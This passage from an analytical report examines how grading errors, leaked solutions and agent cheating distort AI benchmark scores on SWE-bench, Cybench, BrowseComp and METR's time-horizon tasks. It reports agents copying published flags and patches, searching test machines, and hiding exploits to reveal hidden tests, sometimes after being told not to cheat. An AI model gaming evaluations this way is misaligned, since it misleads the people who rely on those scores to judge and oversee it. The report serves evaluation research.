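This can reverse the pattern in the worked example. Suppose b stays at 0.2, but the grader accepts 5% of the weak model's failures and 40% of the strong model's. The weak model, which truly solves 20% of tasks, scores 20%. The strong model, which truly solves 60%, scores 64% instead of 52%. The strong model's score is no longer too low, and the measured gap between the models is 44 points, larger than the true gap of 40.

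The assumption of constant error rates also fails when grading errors are concentrated in particular tasks. On τ-bench, an agent that does nothing always passes 19 of the 50 airline tasks and fails the other 31, so the false-pass rate depends on which tasks a model gets wrong. Cheating can also raise the rate.

Developers usually want to know whether a new version is better than the last one. Across 20 upgrades and three judges, Li found that the judges' ratings overstated the new version's gain by an average of 2.8 points. In one upgrade of an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the share of repairs that passed the tests fell by 0.4 points, but ratings by the judges GPT-5 mini and GPT-6 Sol showed gains of 8.0 and 9.6 points.

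Correcting the new version's score with the old version's error rates raised the average error in the comparison from 3.8 to 19.5 points. The correction divides by 1 − a − b, which is about 0.21 for GPT-5 mini's median rates, so a 5-point shift from a change in the judge's errors becomes a 24-point error in the corrected score. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) recommends correcting a score only where the labelled sample covers the agent under test, and otherwise reporting a range. Li recommends labelling a sample of both versions' current outputs. Once evaluators had labels for 80 of the repair tasks, adding the judge's verdicts narrowed the margin of error by only 5%.

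## SWE-bench: leaked solutions, over-strict tests and patches that maintainers reject

SWE-bench Verified tests whether AI agents can repair real software, and AI companies have quoted its scores in many of their launches since 2024. Several research groups have audited it and found large errors, some that raise scores and some that lower them.

Each of its 500 tasks starts with an issue, which is a bug report or change request filed on the code-sharing site GitHub for one of 12 open-source Python projects. The agent gets the issue's text and the project's code from before the repair, and it produces a patch, or set of edits to the code. The grader then runs two sets of hidden tests. The first set fails on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed. The second set passes on the old code and is run again to check that the patch hasn't broken something else. The agent solves the task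 only if its patch passes every test in both sets.

The tests come from the pull request that closed the issue. A pull request is a proposed change that a project's maintainers review and may merge into the code. The developer wrote the tests to confirm one particular fix, and had no reason to make them accept every other good fix or reject every bad one.

The tests in the original SWE-bench (2023) rejected many valid patches. OpenAI therefore had 93 software developers review 1,699 of the tasks, and in August 2024 it released 500 without major problems as SWE-bench Verified. *RoboBugBench* (2026) points out that the reviewers checked whether the tests reject valid patches, but not whether they accept wrong ones.

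### Tests that reject correct patches

The 2024 review missed many false fails. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a second audit, in which at least six experienced engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 runs. They found that 82 of these tasks (59.4%) had faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible even for the best model or human programmer.

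In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests accept only one way of writing the fix. OpenAI calls these narrow tests. In one task from pylint, a code checker, the tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions. A patch that solves the problem without a function of that name fails with an import error. Another 18.8% of the tasks have what OpenAI calls wide tests, which check for things the issue didn't ask for. One of these tasks is based on a pull request that fixed three separate bugs in a function in SymPy, a mathematics library. The tests cover all three bugs, but the agent sees a description of only one. A further 5.1% of the tasks had various other problems.

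The 59.4% error rate covers only tasks that OpenAI picked because o3 kept failing them. It can't be applied to the whole benchmark, because models tend to fail any task whose tests reject correct patches. The rate for the full set is at least 16%, which is what it would be if the other 362 tasks had no faults. That minimum is above the 5–10% that the research group Epoch AI had estimated earlier, according to its *SWE-bench Verified* page, which now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

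Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, estimated how many of the 500 tasks have over-strict tests. They gave two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, the issue and hidden tests for each task, and flagged the task if both models thought that some reasonable correct patch would fail. They flagged 23% of the benchmark. Among tasks that earlier evidence had already shown to be over-strict or sound, they flagged 89% of the over-strict ones and 4% of the sound ones. The rate depended heavily on which tasks were sampled. They flagged 85% of the tasks that none of the top 30 agents on the public leaderboard had solved, but only 5% of those that at least 90% of the agents had solved.

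To measure how much this lowers scores, Aggarwal and Hu had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the tests on the flagged tasks, then regraded 2,186 patches that had failed only the tests for the repair itself, and 61% passed. Counting these as successes would add 33 to 60 tasks to each agent's total, with a median of 45, or 9 percentage points. They treat these gains as an upper bound because a wrong patch can also pass a looser test. When the model loosened tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed.

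### Tests that accept wrong patches

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, looked for the opposite error. They had a language model write extra tests for code that the repair affects but the original tests never run. They then generated slightly faulty versions of the human patch that still passed, and wrote further tests to catch them. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 (19.78%) of the 11,041 patches from the top 30 agents that the benchmark had accepted. The average score fell by 14.56 points. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which put it in fifth place.

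Estimates of this error vary widely. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, found that 7.8% of patches were counted as correct even though they failed the project developers' own test suite. In *SWE-Proof* (2026), an adversarial auditor rejected 26.8% of the patches that had passed every test. UTBoost, an older method that Yu and colleagues use for comparison, strengthened the tests on only 10 of the 500 tasks and lowered the leading score by one point.

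The estimates depend partly on how thoroughly the researchers looked for wrong patches and what they counted as wrong. The auditor in *SWE-Proof* searches for a test that the human patch passes and the agent's patch fails. Such a test shows that the two patches behave differently, but the issue may not specify which behaviour is correct.

The same doubt applies to the main example in *SWE-ABS*, an issue about adding a new way to pass a password to a database program. The human patch first converts the password to text. Twenty-five agent patches don't, so they fail if the password was set as a number, and Yu and colleagues call them wrong. But the issue, as they summarise it, doesn't mention passwords that aren't text, so a reviewer using Aggarwal and Hu's definition might call the new test over-strict. Yu and colleagues did have a model look for and loosen tests that were too closely tied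 to the human patch, which should limit this problem without removing it.

### Solutions in the training data

The issues and their fixes are public, so a model may have seen both in training. OpenAI checked for this by having GPT-5 question OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. For each task, GPT-5 received the issue, the human-written patch and the hidden tests, then had 15 turns to draw out details that the tested model hadn't been given. It could vary its questions, the system prompt and the opening words of the model's reply. One judge model rated how much new information the tested model revealed, and another checked the strongest cases to make sure GPT-5 hadn't told the model too much.

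All three models revealed something:

- GPT-5.2 saw a fragment of an issue about the web framework Django and produced the repair, including the file, the method and the exact condition that the human patch had added.
- Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the astronomy library Astropy word for word, and recalled the code beneath it that the patch had removed.
- Gemini 3 Flash received nothing but a task's ID. It returned details of the issue, the new rule for valid usernames and the line numbers of the change.

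The Gemini example is the most convincing, because nobody could guess line numbers from an ID. The Claude example is weaker evidence of a leaked answer than it looks, because the lines Claude recalled were in Astropy's code before the repair, and an agent taking the test can read them anyway. In the GPT-5.2 example, the fragment included the instruction not to query the database when the username is missing, which already suggests most of the repair. The stronger evidence of a leak is that the model also gave a second condition, for a missing password.

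OpenAI published examples of affected tasks but no count. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) counted them. Human experts revealed each issue to a model piece by piece, without any code, and noted when the model produced something about the task that it hadn't yet been told. Every model tested did so on more than 65% of the tasks, and recalled part of the actual patch or the hidden tests on more than 18%.

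The 65% includes cases where the model only named the right file or function, which a good programmer can sometimes guess. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites an experiment in which models named file paths correctly up to 76% of the time for SWE-bench Verified, but also up to 53% of the time for files from outside the benchmark, so much of the 76% is probably informed guessing. Another common test for memorization measures how predictable a text is to a model, but it needs the model's internal probabilities, which most commercial services don't provide. A third test compares an agent's patch with the human one. *SWE Atlas* (2026) used it on a different set of coding tasks and found little overlap, which makes word-for-word copying unlikely, though a model could still remember the idea behind a repair and write it differently.

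Chen and colleagues measured how many points leaks add to a score, which none of the methods above shows. They disguised the tasks by rewording the issue, renaming files and functions, reordering the code and rewriting parts of it, without changing how the software behaves. Scores on SWE-bench Verified fell by 6.0 to 14.4 points. The same disguise left scores unchanged on tasks newer than the models, so it doesn't seem to make the work harder. Most of the models were small, such as GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, and the effect on the strongest models could be larger or smaller.

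Some of those lost points probably reflect general familiarity with Django or SymPy rather than memory of a particular fix. That familiarity is useful to someone who wants a model to work on Django, so counting it in the score is an error only if the score is meant to apply to unfamiliar software too.

### The 31 tasks that should have been almost impossible

OpenAI first noticed the contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. In one of them, from Django, the hidden tests require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that Django had added a parameter of that name in version 4.1 or 4.2, and that hidden tests would check the new behaviour.

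This task had both a downward and an upward bias. The over-strict test would have failed any patch that used a different name, and the leaked knowledge supplied the right one. The score doesn't show whether GPT-5.2 could have written a working repair without the leak. If it could, the pass is the correct grade, because the leak only supplied the name the test required. If it needed the leak to find the repair at all, the pass overstates its ability.

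Removing only one of the two errors can make a score less accurate. Suppose two models are equally good at programming, but only one was trained on Django's release notes. The other model's working patch will fail the hidden tests because it uses a different name. A model with no leaked knowledge would look worse than it is. The 31 tasks make up 6.2% of the benchmark, and the best published score had risen by only 6 points, from 74.9% to 80.9%, in the six months before the audit. Better recall of such details could in principle explain the whole rise. OpenAI concluded that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflect how much of it was in a model's training data, and stopped reporting the score.

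However, leaked knowledge may not explain all 31, and OpenAI shows the model's reasoning for only one. An agent can also pass an over-strict test by guessing well or by following the conventions in the surrounding code. Aggarwal and Hu found four tasks where the tests require a detail that the issue leaves open, such as an exact error message, yet nearly all the top agents pass.

### Patches that maintainers would not merge

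A patch can pass every test and still be unacceptable to the project's maintainers. In March 2026, METR published a study in which four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 patches by AI agents. The patches covered 95 of the benchmark's issues and came from five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet (the oldest) to Claude Sonnet 4.5 (the newest). The maintainers decided whether to merge each patch or ask for changes, without being told whether a human or an AI had written it.

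Maintainers don't always agree with each other, or with decisions their own project made years ago. METR therefore mixed in 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR divided the agents' results by this figure, so a model whose patches maintainers would merge on 34% of the issues gets an adjusted score of 50%.

After this adjustment, the benchmark's scores were on average 24.2 points higher than the maintainers' (standard error 2.7). Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. The standard error doesn't include the uncertainty in the 68% figure, which is based on only 47 patches. Including it would raise the standard error to roughly 4 points, and the gap would still be far too large to be due to chance.

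The maintainers had three main reasons for rejecting patches that had passed the tests: some didn't properly solve the problem, some broke other code, and some worked but were badly written or ignored the project's standards. Only the first two kinds are false passes if the benchmark is meant to measure working repairs, but all three are if it is meant to predict what a project would accept. The mix of reasons also changed from model to model. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, the share of patches that maintainers would merge barely rose, but many patches that would once have failed the tests now fell short only on code quality.

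The gap ranged from 18.3 points for scikit-learn to 43.1 for pytest. Pytest and Sphinx had only one reviewer each, so some of this variation may come from differences in how strict the maintainers were.

Each agent had a single attempt, whereas a human developer would normally get comments from a reviewer and try again. METR thinks better prompting and elicitation could probably fix many of the code quality problems, and it doesn't claim that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable patches. The runs also came from Epoch AI's older harness, and scores improved significantly when Epoch AI upgraded its harness, environments and token limits in February 2026. METR guesses that the upgrade would raise the benchmark's scores and the maintainers' scores about equally, but nobody has checked.

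### One valid patch in 27 issues

The maintainers also reviewed 31 patches, covering 27 issues, that had failed the hidden tests. The tests had rejected a valid patch on only one of those issues (3.7%). This figure isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's 59.4%, because OpenAI checked whether a task's tests would reject some correct patches, while METR checked whether particular rejected patches were good. Many patches that fail an over-strict test are also wrong.

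The samples also differ. OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model kept failing. METR's 31 patches came from a pilot and a later check, and covered three of the benchmark's 12 projects. METR notes that it didn't choose them at random. Even in a random sample, one case in 27 would be compatible with any true rate from about 1% to 18%.

Aggarwal and Hu's results seem to imply a higher rate. A typical agent in the top 30 fails about 130 of the 500 tasks, and about 45 of those failures, roughly a third, pass under looser tests. But METR's maintainers applied a stricter standard. They rejected roughly half of the patches that had passed the tests, so they would presumably reject many of these too. If they rejected half, the rate would fall to about 17%, just inside the range consistent with METR's small sample.

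METR's main result assumes that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. Correcting for the 3.7% made little difference. If 9 points' worth of good patches had failed the tests, as in Aggarwal and Hu's upper estimate, and maintainers would merge half of them, the gap would shrink from 24 points to about 20.

### SWE-Bench Pro

When OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. The public part has 731 tasks in Python, Go, JavaScript and TypeScript, and the repairs are longer than those in Verified and often span several files. Within eight months, the top score rose from 23.3% to 80.3%.

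By July 2026, OpenAI had audited this benchmark too and withdrawn its recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks, which OpenAI checked in two ways. In the first, AI agents investigated each task by running tests and reading the code, and a researcher made the final judgement. This found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the second, five engineers reviewed each suspicious task and identified 249 as broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30%. The real number could be higher, because its reviewers didn't examine the 445 tasks that the filter passed.

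Most of the fault types, such as over-strict tests and prompts that leave out a requirement, had appeared in the earlier audit. This time OpenAI also looked for tests so weak that an incomplete fix passes. The engineers named this as the most common fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, but the AI-assisted review did so in only 4.1%. Weak tests are probably harder to spot than over-strict ones because they produce passes rather than repeated, puzzling failures.

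A score of 80.3% means the model passed about 587 tasks, but only 482 to 531 tasks remain once the broken ones are removed. So at least 56 of its passes, and perhaps more than 100, must have been on tasks that reviewers considered broken. Weak tests could account for some of these. For the rest, the model must have guessed or worked out an unstated requirement, or already known the solution.

Some agents looked up the solution. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* notes that the ratings company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because models were copying repairs from the projects' histories. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) found in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* that one leading model had copied the human solution word for word from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model still solved 237 of those 351 tasks.

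Copying therefore raised this model's score by about 114 tasks, or 16 percentage points. Discarding every copied solution would have lowered the score by 48 points, leaving it 32 points too low. A model that copies an answer may well have been able to solve the task itself, so the amount of copying is a poor guide to how much it inflated the score.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* is a repaired version of the benchmark, produced partly by its original makers. It changes 391 tasks and discards 89, together 66% of the original. Sorting these 480 tasks by their main fault gives a rough idea of whether the errors lowered or raised scores. In 403, the fault was an unstated requirement, a contradiction between the instructions and the tests, or a defect in the grading software, all of which tend to make correct patches fail. In 56, leaked hints or weak tests made the task too easy. These counts don't measure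 the effect on scores, and many of the defects in the grading software only caused occasional crashes or timeouts.

In the new version, the agent can use the internet only to reach the model, and the grader applies the agent's patch to a fresh copy of the software. The fresh copy matters because some agents that couldn't download a missing component built a fake one, which passed in their own workspace but failed in the fresh copy. Under these rules, Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the 642 remaining tasks, and the weakest of the 11 systems tested solves 87.2%. Dan and colleagues caution that the public repairs are older than the models, so the models may still have memorised them during training.

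### The direction of the net error

As a measure of how often agents correctly repair tasks like those in SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark has two main grading errors, accepting wrong patches and rejecting correct ones, which partly cancel. The top 30 agents average about 73.6%. Excluding the accepted patches that fail Yu and colleagues' stronger tests lowers that average by 14.6 points, and including the rejected patches that pass Aggarwal and Hu's looser tests raises it by 9, to about 68%. The original average would then be about 6 points too high.

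That sign is uncertain. If half of the patches that the stronger tests reject are acceptable, the score is about 2 points too low, but if half of the patches that the looser tests accept are wrong, it is 10 points too high. Contamination makes an upward error more likely when the score is used to estimate performance on new issues in unfamiliar software, since disguising the code lowered the tested models' scores by 6 to 14 points. Those points can't simply be added to the other errors, because some of the lost passes may have been good patches that passed an over-strict test because of memorization.

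Scores from the older harnesses probably understated the best achievable performance. The tests rejected some correct patches, a better harness raised the scores significantly, and the agents had no chance to respond to criticism. Nobody has measured how well an agent could do on Verified with strong elicitation and an accurate grader, so the size of this error is unknown. On the repaired SWE-Bench Pro, a model already scores 99.4%, so better elicitation could add at most 0.6 points to its score.

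The scores in METR's study clearly overstated how many patches each of the three projects would merge. This finding covers first attempts by agents from 2024 and 2025, and METR warns that newer models might do better. Merging is also only a proxy for real-world effect, since a badly written patch that works could still save a developer time, and studying a patch for an hour before rejecting it takes up a maintainer's time.

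## Security challenges passed by finding the published answer

Looked-up solutions also inflate scores on hacking tests. Many of these tests are capture-the-flag challenges, which come from competitions for human hackers. The organisers accept a secret string, the flag, as proof that a competitor broke into the target.

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) turned 40 such challenges from four competitions into a benchmark for AI agents. The agent gets a short description of the goal, some starter files and a command line. In a typical task, the agent's own copy of the target contains a dummy flag, and only the live server holds the real one. The agent scores 1 if it obtains the real flag and 0 otherwise. The benchmark measures difficulty by how long the first human team took to solve the challenge, which ranges from 2 minutes to almost 25 hours. In 2024, the best models solved only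 challenges that a human team had solved within 11 minutes.

Developers cite results on security challenges as evidence of offensive capability. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 includes Cybench among its cyber evaluations, alongside Anthropic's own tests of web attacks, cryptography and network intrusion.

### What a matching string proves

CAISI, the AI testing centre at NIST, found that models often tried to guess Cybench flags and never succeeded. A correct flag is therefore unlikely to be a lucky guess, but it doesn't show how the model got it. During the competition, a correct flag is good evidence of a break-in because nobody has published the answer yet. Afterwards, competitors and organisers post walkthroughs, some of which include the flag. The grader accepts a copied flag because it is identical to a captured one. An evaluator has to read the transcript of the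 model's actions to find out whether it copied the flag.

Zhang and colleagues chose recent challenges so that models were less likely to have seen the solutions in training. CAISI notes that this doesn't help if the model can search the web during the test. Cutting off the internet isn't always enough either, because CAISI's agents once found a Cybench flag accidentally left in a configuration file.

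A grader that checks for damage instead of a string can also give credit for invalid solutions. Hamin and Edelman report that, on CAISI's private version of CVE-Bench, models got undeserved credit in at least 4.8% of runs by overloading the target server instead of exploiting the intended flaw.

### 22 models with a search tool

The largest study of this problem comes from Dreadnode, a security company that ran the tests on its own commercial platform. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) gave 22 models from seven developers the 23 Cybench challenges of medium difficulty. Each model had a command line and web search tools, and could work for 30 minutes or 1,000 steps. It tried each challenge once under each of three sets of instructions, for a total of 1,518 runs. The baseline instructions didn't mention cheating. The standard version told the model to solve the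 challenge legitimately and not look for the flag or solution online. The severe version listed forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure.

A language model judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, read every transcript for signs of cheating. A program then searched for suspicious patterns the judge had missed. These misses tended to occur in long transcripts. The judge rechecked the cases where it and the program disagreed, and a human reviewer settled any remaining disagreements. Kouremetis and colleagues didn't measure the judge's accuracy on these transcripts beforehand.

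| Instructions | Runs with attempted cheating | Pass rate | Pass rate without cheating | Share of passes with cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 33.0% | 41.5% | 26.1% | 37.1% |
| Standard | 18.6% | 42.2% | 36.0% | 14.7% |
| Severe | 8.5% | 36.6% | 34.4% | 5.9% |

The standard row covers 21 models, because one run of Grok 4.20 ended almost at once and Kouremetis and colleagues excluded it.

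At baseline, 21 of the 22 models cheated at least once. In 161 of the 167 runs with attempted cheating, the model looked for the answer online. In 15, it searched the test's own machine or files, and some runs involved both. The severe instructions reduced the number of runs with online searches for answers to 25, but runs with searches of the machine or files rose slightly, to 20. In seven runs, a model mentioned the severe instructions in its reasoning and then cheated.

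NIST doesn't limit "cheating" to breaking stated rules, so the term can cover models at baseline, which broke none, even if it seems harsh. The score is the same whether or not the model could tell that it was cheating.

### How much of the score was inflation

The baseline figures suggest that cheating added about 15 percentage points to the average score. This is probably an overestimate because, as on SWE-Bench Pro, models may look up answers to tasks they could have solved themselves. The other two conditions suggest that this happened often. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19 challenges at baseline, only eight of them without cheating. Under the standard instructions, it passed 20, all without cheating. GPT-5.4 went from two passes without cheating to nine.

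Across the 21 models with valid runs in every condition, passes without cheating rose from 130 at baseline to 174 under the standard instructions. Including passes with cheating, the baseline total was 205. If 174 is a fair estimate of what these models could solve honestly, cheating inflated the baseline score by 31 passes in 483 runs, or about 6 percentage points. That may be an overestimate, because the models also made 30 passes with cheating under the standard instructions. If they could have solved all of those tasks honestly, the inflation was close to zero.

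Searching for an answer can also lower a score. In 89 of the baseline runs, the model tried to cheat and still failed, and some of those searches may have used time it needed for the challenge.

Results for single models are less reliable because each model tried each challenge only once per condition. Even when no cheating occurred, the outcome of a task changed between conditions 18.9% of the time. Kouremetis and colleagues therefore advise against interpreting differences of four tasks or fewer. The rise for Claude Opus 4.8, from eight clean passes to 20, is much larger. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), a shorter version for the company's website, claims that anti-cheating instructions backfired in four models, but the full paper treats the increases in cheating as noise.

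The effect of an instruction may also depend on the benchmark. Kouremetis and colleagues report that a rule against cheating cut the pass rate on CTFusion, another set of hacking challenges, by 29% in relative terms. In their own study, the standard instructions left the pass rate almost unchanged.

### Why earlier audits found less cheating

Before this study, cheating on Cybench looked rare. Hamin and Edelman had reported it in 0.3% of CAISI's runs. According to Kouremetis and colleagues, Stein, Brown and colleagues (2026) had found it in 16 of 464 successful runs (3.4%) in the Meerkat study.

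CAISI's percentage is a share of all runs, while the Meerkat study's is a share of successful runs only. Dreadnode's baseline figure is 15.4% of all runs (78 of 506), about 50 times as high as CAISI's, and 37.1% of successful runs, about 11 times as high as the Meerkat study's.

The choice of tasks explains little of the gap between Dreadnode's rate and CAISI's. CAISI used all 40 Cybench challenges, while Dreadnode used 23 of them. Even if every case CAISI found had been among those 23, and every challenge had the same number of runs, CAISI's rate on those 23 would have been only about 0.5%.

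The models and their tools probably matter much more. CAISI found only four cases, three by GPT-5 and one by o3, and most of the other models in its records were older. CAISI's agents also had to reach the internet through general programming tools, whereas Dreadnode gave its agents a search tool. DeepSeek's R1-0528, the only model in both studies, had that tool in Dreadnode's runs but never tried to cheat. That suggests the tool alone doesn't explain the difference, but the evidence is limited to one weak model that passed none of the challenges at baseline.

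The definitions differ as well. Kouremetis and colleagues count a pass as cheated if the model searched for that particular challenge, even if it found nothing useful, so their count probably includes some passes where the search didn't help. CAISI counted only runs that a model solved by cheating. It required an average confidence of at least 5 out of 10 from the models that reviewed the transcripts, and people then checked each case. CAISI's count probably misses some real cases, and CAISI calls its figure a lower bound.

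Instructions could explain much of the gap with Meerkat. Kouremetis and colleagues suggest that earlier evaluations may have included rules against cheating, though they don't show how many did. In their own data, the severe instructions alone reduced the share of passes that involved cheating from 37.1% to 5.9%, not far above Meerkat's 3.4%.

Tests at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) fit this explanation. Its hacking challenges come with rules, but *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model AISI checked still tried to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. In Dreadnode's study, the same model tried to cheat in 56.5% of runs at baseline, 30.4% under the standard instructions and 8.7% under the severe ones. AISI's 14.1% falls between the last two rates, although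 the challenges were different.

Frequent attempts to cheat don't have to inflate a published score. AISI reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes capability results, and says that, to the best of its knowledge, no successful cheating has gone uncaught in those results. It can't rely on asking the models instead, because they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time.

Kouremetis and colleagues found that four of the seven developers in their study publish material on cyber evaluations, but none of those four reports checking the results for cheating. OpenAI had already corrected its deep research model's results for cheating in 2025. The paper singles out Anthropic for reporting pass rates near 100% on Cybench for Claude Opus 4.6 without an audit. That criticism is fair, but it doesn't show that the score was badly inflated. Under Dreadnode's severe instructions, the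 same model solved 17 of the 23 medium challenges without cheating, with one attempt at each.

### Claude Opus 4.6 and BrowseComp

Anthropic did correct the same model's score on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions that test whether an agent can find obscure information on the web. Searching is the whole task, so an evaluator can't treat it as cheating. The problem arises when the agent finds a leaked answer instead of working it out from other sources.

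In March 2026, an improved detection method flagged 11 questions that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved in an unintended way, in a setup where one copy of the model directed several others. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those questions. The model still got eight right, and its score fell by 0.24 points, from 86.81% to 86.57%. Marking all 11 wrong would have lowered it by about 0.9 points.

In a separate setup with a single copy of the model, Anthropic found three further cases. It marked those answers wrong without rerunning the problems, which cut the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. The model might have solved some of them without the published answer, so this correction may be slightly too large.

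The result of a rerun also depends on the model. For the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic again flagged 11 questions, but only five answers were still right when the questions were rerun without the leaks.

The effect on BrowseComp was tiny compared with Dreadnode's results, partly because Anthropic was correcting scores that had already been through a check for cheating. Leaked answers to BrowseComp may also be harder to find than walkthroughs of old hacking competitions.

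### When finding the answer should count

A model may seem to deserve credit for searching the web, since a capable human attacker could do the same. AISI deliberately left internet access on in one set of tests for this reason. Blocking the internet to prevent cheating can make a model's score too low, because the model also loses access to manuals, software and research on attack techniques. Kouremetis and colleagues don't count looking up attack techniques as cheating.

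Whether a looked-up answer deserves credit depends on what the score is meant to measure. If it is meant to measure how many old competition challenges an agent can complete with web access, a copied flag is a legitimate pass and the 41.5% needs no correction, but few people need that measurement.

Whether to allow search is harder to decide when a test is meant to measure real-world effect. Companies sometimes run software with a known flaw and published instructions for exploiting it. A model that can find those instructions and adapt them to a company's system is more dangerous than one that can't, so a test of that ability should let the model search. But a Cybench walkthrough can give away far more, because it describes the exact system in the test and may even print the flag. CAISI asks whether the information would be available in the situation that the test imitates. The flag would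 not be, because it stands for data that an attacker could not find online before anyone had broken in.

Finding published answers doesn't help a model attack a system whose flaws nobody has published. OpenAI was worried about this situation when it had GPT-5.6 Sol attack widely used, well-defended software. A model that copied Cybench flags because it couldn't solve the challenges could fail completely at that task, while one that copied them to save time might succeed, and their Cybench scores would look the same. Evaluators can tell the two apart with challenges that have no public solution, either newly written or from a live competition.

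## Three time horizons for one model: GPT-5.6 Sol

On Cybench, cheating raised the average score by at most 15 percentage points. METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol estimated the model's "time horizon", METR's measure of how long a task a model can handle. The estimate ranged from about 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR treated cheated runs.

### From human times to a horizon

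METR first finds out how long each task takes people. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks as quickly as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which gives one very slow attempt less weight than an ordinary average would. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses expert estimates or times from quality checks. According to METR (2026), the current suite has 228 tasks, 31 of which take a person eight hours or more. Only five of those 31 have measured human times.

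The model then attempts each task six times, in a harness that METR has chosen using a separate, smaller set of tasks. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which falls from near 1 for very short tasks to near 0 for very long ones:

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here P is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, and β sets how steeply P falls as tasks get longer. The curve depends on the logarithm of t, so going from one hour to two counts for as much as going from eight to 16. When t equals h, P is one half for any β, so h is the 50% time horizon. If h is two hours and β is 1, the model has an 80% chance on half-hour tasks and a 20% chance on eight-hour ones.

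Success rates vary widely among tasks of similar length, which the curve doesn't show. GPT-5, whose horizon METR put at about 2 hours 17 minutes, always solved about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest.

A time horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, not by how long a model can work unsupervised. Models usually finish much faster. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that a model can do two hours of an expert's normal job. The people METR times are new to the task, and someone who already knew the project would often need less time. The tasks are also tidier than most real work. Both differences make the horizon too high as a measure of how long a real job a model can do.

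### Sol's cheated runs

METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested in its standard harness. In some runs, Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's hidden tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheated runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | Assumption about honest work on those runs |
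|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Sol would never have succeeded |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Sol would have succeeded as often as on its other runs |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given | Sol would always have succeeded |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It regards any estimate above 16 hours as unreliable because so few of its current tasks are that long. The upper end of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

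Even the narrowest interval spans a factor of eight. METR's range for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, was 75 to 350 minutes, a factor of less than five. Neither interval includes uncertainty about which scoring rule to use, because METR calculates its intervals by resampling tasks and runs, which captures only random error.

Statisticians would call this a missing-data problem. METR knows what Sol did on the cheated runs, but nobody saw what it would have done if it had worked honestly. Suppose that, at some task length, a model cheats on a share c of its runs and solves a share p of the others. Let q be the share of the cheated runs that it would have solved honestly. Its honest success rate is then

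(1 − c)p + cq

Counting cheated runs as failures assumes the model would have solved none of them honestly (q = 0), counting them as successes assumes it would have solved all of them (q = 1), and discarding them assumes it would have solved them at the same rate as the other runs (q = p). If a model cheats on 40% of its runs and solves half of the rest, its honest success rate is between 30% and 70%, and discarding the cheated runs gives 50%.

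That range is only as reliable as the cheating detection. METR searches transcripts with language models and keywords, and several people then review the flagged runs. Any cheat they miss raises even the lowest figure. Limits on the success rate also don't translate exactly into limits on the horizon, because METR fits one curve to all the tasks. Extra successes on short tasks alone can make the curve steeper, so that it crosses 50% success at a shorter task length.

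### Why discarding the runs doesn't help

Discarding the runs in which Sol cheated isn't neutral, because Sol didn't cheat at random. METR found that discarding them left it with no data for several informative long tasks. You'd expect this pattern from a model that cheats when it gets stuck, since it gets stuck more often on hard problems.

A hypothetical example shows how much this can change the result. A model makes 100 attempts at each of three task lengths. It cheats only when it is stuck, so it would have failed every cheated run anyway.

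| Human time | Honest successes | Cheated runs | Rate if cheats fail | Rate if discarded | Rate if cheats succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 90 | 5 | 90% | 95% | 95% |
| 4 hours | 70 | 15 | 70% | 82% | 85% |
| 16 hours | 40 | 45 | 40% | 73% | 85% |

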